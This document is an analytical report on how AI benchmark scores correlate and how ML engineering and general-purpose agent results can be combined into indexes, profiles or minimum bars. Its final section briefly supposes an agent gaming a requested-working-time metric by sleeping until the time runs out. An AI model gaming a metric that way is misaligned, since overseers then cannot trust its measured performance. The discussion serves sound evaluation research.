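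*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) similarly found that, across 39 models and 14 benchmarks, models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and reported rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.97 between six other measures and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from an independent testing firm.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation, to look for the structure behind these correlations. The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and of similar size, so it resembles a general ability. The second component was only borderline significant. It favored agents' work in simulated offices and on computers over vision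 and advanced math, and the models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. The remaining components looked like noise.

These results depend on the method. Many models lacked scores on some tests, so the analysis filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which probably makes the data look simpler than they are. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study of language models found three separate factors, while another found only one.

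A common factor also has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability drives performance on many tasks. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at the same time because customers want all of them. Both would produce high correlations, but only the deep explanation would justify expecting a model with high scores to be good at something nobody had tested or trained it on. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic has focused on agentic coding and its models weren't exceptional at advanced math.

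### Old models make correlations look higher

The range of models matters a great deal. Epoch AI's data on METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Someone choosing between this month's best models compares a much narrower range.

Suppose two tests have a correlation of r across all models, and a chosen group has only u times the full spread of scores on the first test. If the relationship is linear with constant scatter, the correlation within the group is

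r(group) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 1/3, the correlation between the same two tests falls to about 0.57, because the group no longer includes the very weak models that are easy to identify with either test.

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which six models scored between 86 and 88 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU but differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. This was partly because MMLU was close to saturation, and partly because the models took MMLU before the final stages of training and SWE-bench Verified after them, so the result doesn't show that knowledge and software engineering are unrelated.

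Small samples are another problem. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can do research on the inner workings of language models, reports a rank correlation of 0.80 with the Artificial Analysis index, but across only four models. Four of the 24 possible orders of four models would give a correlation of at least 0.80, so there would be a one-in-six chance of such a result if the two tests were unrelated. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang and Han, 2026), a study of agent-safety tests, found a correlation of −0.64 between two benchmarks with seven models, but +0.02 with 18.

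### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves unexplained

The square of the correlation between two scores is the share of variation in one that the other can account for. A correlation of 0.9 explains 81% of the variance and leaves 19% unexplained. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.934 between the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Arena Elo, a rating based on people's preferences between models' responses. That correlation leaves about 13% unexplained.

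The 19% matters more for some purposes than others. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that two randomly chosen agents come in the same order on both tests is

P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.9, this is about 86%. One test is then enough for a rough ranking, although the two tests will often order agents with similar scores differently.

Predicting a particular agent's score is harder. Suppose general-purpose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.9 with ML engineering scores. If we predict the general-purpose scores from the ML engineering scores, the errors will have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.19, or about 6.5 points. An agent with a predicted score of 70% could easily have an actual score of 60% or 80%.

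Some or all of the unexplained variation may be noise, though. The reliability of a test is the share of variation in its scores that comes from real differences between the agents. Noise lowers the correlation that researchers observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If both tests have a reliability of 0.9, scores for two perfectly correlated abilities will correlate at only 0.9. The 19% of variance that the scores don't share would then be entirely measurement error, and we would learn nothing new from the second test about how the agents differ.

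Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated this kind of reliability from 29,923 runs on the Princeton group's nine benchmarks, including GAIA. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models regardless of harness. A modest correlation between two benchmarks could therefore reflect different harnesses as much as different abilities.

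Noise is an even bigger problem for diagnosis, which depends on the gap between an agent's two scores. If both tests have the same reliability and the same spread of scores, then

reliability of the gap = (reliability of each test − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.95 and their scores correlate at 0.9, the difference between an agent's two scores has a reliability of only 0.5, so half the variation in that difference across agents would be noise. Pooling many results that share a common factor helps to rank agents, but diagnosing their strengths and weaknesses requires precise measurements of abilities that differ.

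### The same agents on both kinds of test

Nobody seems to have published a correlation between MLE-bench and GAIA scores for the same agents, which would be the most direct evidence. The closest data come from *BRIDGE*, in which Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) ran models in the same simple harness on 38 MLE-bench competitions, SWE-bench Verified and GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. They also used METR's tasks and a cybersecurity benchmark. Each MLE-bench competition gave three pass/fail results, for whether the agent produced a valid file, beat the median human and won a medal.

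They used all these results to estimate one ability score for each model and one difficulty score for each task. On METR's tasks, the estimated difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of the time people needed. So a single scale is useful for estimating how long tasks take people. But they assumed a single ability from the start, and a good fit to human times doesn't show that ML engineering needs no separate score.

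*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combines 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks. It also fits a single ability score for each model, and the resulting ranking has a rank correlation of 0.84 with ECI across 74 models. The collection includes MLE-bench but not AgentBench or GAIA, and MLE-bench supplies only about 1,500 of the records. The correlation with ECI would therefore be much the same even if models ranked differently on ML engineering than on the other benchmarks.

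ECI includes WeirdML, a small test that resembles ML engineering. A model writes code and is scored on the accuracy of its classifications. WeirdML's weight in Epoch AI's general component was 0.26, close to the 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so models that are good in general also tend to be good at WeirdML.

But the measures have diverged over time. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that ECI, METR's time horizon and a math index had been rising two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for earlier ones, but it found no acceleration on version 2 of WeirdML. That benchmark gives models only five attempts and no external tools, and recent training may not have focused on such conditions. The analysis had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. Still, the difference suggests that a correlation among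 past models may not last when developers change what they train for.

There is better evidence that agency metrics add information. The most and least accurate agents on Princeton's GAIA dashboard were equally consistent. GPT-6 Astra kept to requested working times far better than Claude Fable 5.1, although their ECI scores were close. Cost can also differ much more than accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that o4-mini scored 27% on ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, while GPT-5 scored 30% at about five times the cost.

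The independence premise is therefore much more convincing for agency metrics than for a second accuracy score. A general-purpose benchmark probably adds little to a rough ranking of models by ML engineering ability, but it can still reveal a particular weakness in a model.

### Does a joint report improve decisions?

The best test would have some people choose an agent using one score and others choose using both, then compare how well the chosen agents perform. None of these studies did that, so the evidence is indirect.

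Hardy and colleagues estimated each model's general ability from the nine benchmarks, allowing for the harness and for missing results. Their estimates agreed with model rankings on four other agent benchmarks better than a simple average of the nine did, with a mean Kendall's τ of 0.79 against 0.46. If there are no ties, these values mean that about 89% and 73% of model pairs, respectively, were in the same order in both rankings.

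This suggests that combining results can help people choose a model for new tasks, but that a careless average loses much of the benefit. The samples are small, since three of the four outside benchmarks shared only six or seven models with the original nine.

A joint report helps only if it could change what someone does. A developer who wants the strongest model for many kinds of work can get most of the answer from one index. An airline choosing a customer-service agent has little use for a medal rate. A joint report is most useful for a job like the manufacturer's, where the agent must both build a sound model and work for days without much supervision.

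### A single index

ECI and the Artificial Analysis index both reduce many tests to one number, but they do it differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind ECI, describes how to "stitch" benchmarks together through the models they have in common. The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

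With a steepness of 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty would score 88%, and a model one unit below it would score 27%. Epoch AI estimates model capability, benchmark difficulty and steepness together from the scores, which allows an old model to be compared with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model.

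The method has a weakness here because it extracts what the benchmarks have in common. If ML engineering followed a pattern of its own, its curve would be shallow and it would have little influence on the index. The index would then leave out the information that ML engineering was added to provide. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its field.

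Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, also objects to treating equal gains in ECI as equal gains in capability. The shape of the curve fitted to the scores determines what counts as an equal gain, and other curves can fit equally well. This matters much more for claims that progress is accelerating than for rankings.

People chose the weights in the Artificial Analysis index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each weighted at 25%. Most of the weight goes to tests where the model works as an agent, and 5% is for a low hallucination rate. MLE-bench and GAIA are not among the nine.

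### A profile of separate scores

A profile reports each result separately. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of language models, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26.0 on the Artificial Analysis index. It scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. A model with 26 in every category would have the same total, but would score twice as high in science and much lower in knowledge work.

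Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* puts profiles on a common scale. A model with a math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on math tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* used these scores to show that most generations of Claude were better at software engineering than their general scores suggested. A similar score for ML engineering would be easy to interpret, but it would compare models only with one another, so it wouldn't show whether models in general are improving faster at ML engineering than at other work.

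Profiles can also become too long. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) proposes 18 measures for each benchmark, including cost, recovery from errors, rule violations and human interventions. If two agents were equally good and the measures were independent, testing each measure at the 5% level would give about a 60% chance of finding at least one false difference (1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60). A shorter profile, chosen in advance for a particular job, would reduce this risk.

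### A minimum bar on each

A minimum bar prevents strength in one area from making up for a serious weakness in another. The Artificial Analysis index already uses this rule within some of its tests. In AutomationBench-AA, where agents carry out office workflows across several apps, an agent that breaks a guardrail gets zero for the task, no matter how many objectives it met.

The bar for passing can greatly affect scores. Krsteski and colleagues rescored attempts at a set of 1,000 legal tasks with about 60 checks each. Only 0.17% of attempts passed every check, but the average attempt passed 29% of its checks. Requiring an attempt to pass every check makes sense if one error would make a legal document unusable, but the resulting score shows very little about how close the agents came.

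Strict and partial-credit scoring ranked agents almost identically on the three benchmarks that Krsteski and colleagues rescored, with correlations between 0.975 and 1. But each comparison included only 5 to 18 agents, and the checks in each were parts of the same task. Rankings could change more if the thresholds applied to abilities as different as ML engineering and customer service.

### Agency metrics inside ML engineering tasks

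The last option is to record how an agent works while it does technical tasks. A single set of MLE-bench runs could then show cost and consistency as well as medal rate, at little extra expense. These results are easier to interpret than scores from two benchmarks because they come from the same model, harness and tasks.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found in such records that agents were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed when they corrected a tool-use or instruction error partway through a run. This gives developers something specific to investigate, though it doesn't prove that learning to correct errors would raise the success rate.

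For ML engineering, this option with a short profile seems the best choice. It shows differences that accuracy misses, without assuming that a medal and a GAIA answer are worth the same. It can't measure abilities that the tasks don't require, so a developer who cares about web research or handling customers still needs a separate test.

### Two agents under five rules

Suppose agent A scores 0.8 on an ML engineering benchmark and 0.4 on a general-purpose one, while agent B scores 0.6 on both. The better agent depends on how we combine the scores:

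| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 0.57 | 0.60 | B |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| Bar of 0.5 on each test | Fails | Passes | B |
| Mean of the log-odds | 0.49 | 0.41 | A |

In a mean of the two scores, a point gained on one test makes up for a point lost on the other. This would be right for a company whose requests are half ML engineering and half general tasks, if the scores are success rates on those requests, because both agents would complete 60% of them.

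With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving the other. It suits projects that need both abilities. If a project has an ML engineering stage and a general stage, and success at each is independent, A finishes 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of projects and B finishes 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. But the geometric mean makes sense only for scores with a meaningful zero, and a zero on any one score makes the combined score zero, however high the others are.

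Using the minimum implies that an agent is only as useful as its weakest ability. A could improve from 0.8 to 1.0 on ML engineering without raising its combined score. Setting a bar implies the same below the bar and ignores differences above it, so B would rate no higher than an agent that scored just over 0.5 on both tests.

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)). ECI's curve is based on the same scale, but ECI fits that curve to many scores instead of simply averaging them. On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.6 to 0.8 is larger than the step from 0.4 to 0.6, so A's strength outweighs its weakness. The rule assumes that progress becomes harder as scores approach 100%.

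The tie under the arithmetic mean depends on how each test is scaled. If we divide each score by the better agent's score on that test, A has 1.00 and 0.67, B has 0.75 and 1.00, and B has the higher mean, 0.88 against 0.83. This rescaling doesn't change which agent has the higher geometric mean, because it multiplies both agents' geometric means by the same factor.

A user may be able to use both agents, sending the ML engineering work to A and the general work to B. This gives 0.8 on the first and 0.6 on the second, which is better than either agent alone. The option is obvious from a profile but hidden in a single index.

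### The cost of testing both

One pass through MLE-bench takes up to 1,800 GPU hours, so adding it to a general evaluation takes a lot of compute. But a combined evaluation doesn't need every task from every benchmark. In Hardy and colleagues' projections, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. Adding unlimited tasks to one benchmark raised reliability by at most 0.10, because more tasks can't correct for having tested too few harnesses.

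They estimate that running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. Their data didn't include MLE-bench, but at 24 GPU hours per competition, 14 of its competitions would take 336 GPU hours, less than a fifth of a full pass.

A sample of 14 competitions would be useful as one part of a broad ranking, but it would be too small for diagnosis. If an agent's true medal rate were 50%, its measured rate would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Anyone who needs to know how good an agent is at ML engineering in particular would still have to run a larger test.

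Another way to save money is to predict agent scores from cheaper tests. *PACE* (2026) explores this approach, which relies on simpler tests also measuring the planning and coding skills needed for tasks such as fixing software. The predicted scores can't replace a full evaluation for diagnosis because they reflect only what the cheap and expensive tests both measure.

### The choice of weights

Any weighted index reflects someone's opinion about what matters. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 20% of its index to GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, and 14% to Sierra's banking tasks. Version 5.0.1 includes neither. A model especially good at customer service would lose credit through that change even though its abilities stayed the same.

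Estimating the weights from data doesn't fully solve the problem, because people still choose the benchmarks. Lewis points out that adding many difficult coding tests to an index like ECI would tilt it towards models that are good at coding.

A better approach is to base the weights on a particular job. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each ability by how often it appears in a profession's real tasks. In its finance and accounting index, agentic knowledge work counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. These weights have a stated reason, although frequency is an imperfect measure of importance because a rare mistake can do serious harm.

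The objection also matters less when scores are highly correlated. An agent that is better on both tests ranks higher under any positive weights, and with a correlation of 0.9, about 86% of randomly chosen pairs include such an agent. For the remaining pairs, a report could give the weight at which the order changes. For example, agent A might have a higher weighted mean than agent B only when ML engineering counts for more than half.

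### Training to the index

Developers can train their models to do well on the tests in an index. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could lead it to overestimate some models, and cites some evidence that developers of open models train for the tests more aggressively. If an index averages its test scores, developers have a reason to work on whichever test has points that are easiest to gain. Using the lowest score instead gives them a reason to work on the model's weakest area, which is better if the tests are good but still encourages them to train on the tests themselves.

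Keeping tasks private partly prevents developers from training on them. Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench-AA on 657 tasks that aren't public. Developers could still train on similar tasks, but that is less of a problem because a model that learns to handle many similar tasks has gained a real skill.

Combining the two kinds of benchmark makes it harder to raise the total score through one narrow trick, but developers could still neglect abilities that neither kind covers. If the contingent explanation of the common factor is right, they could raise every score in an index without improving those abilities. Agency metrics can also be gamed, since an agent can meet a requested working time by sleeping until the time runs out.
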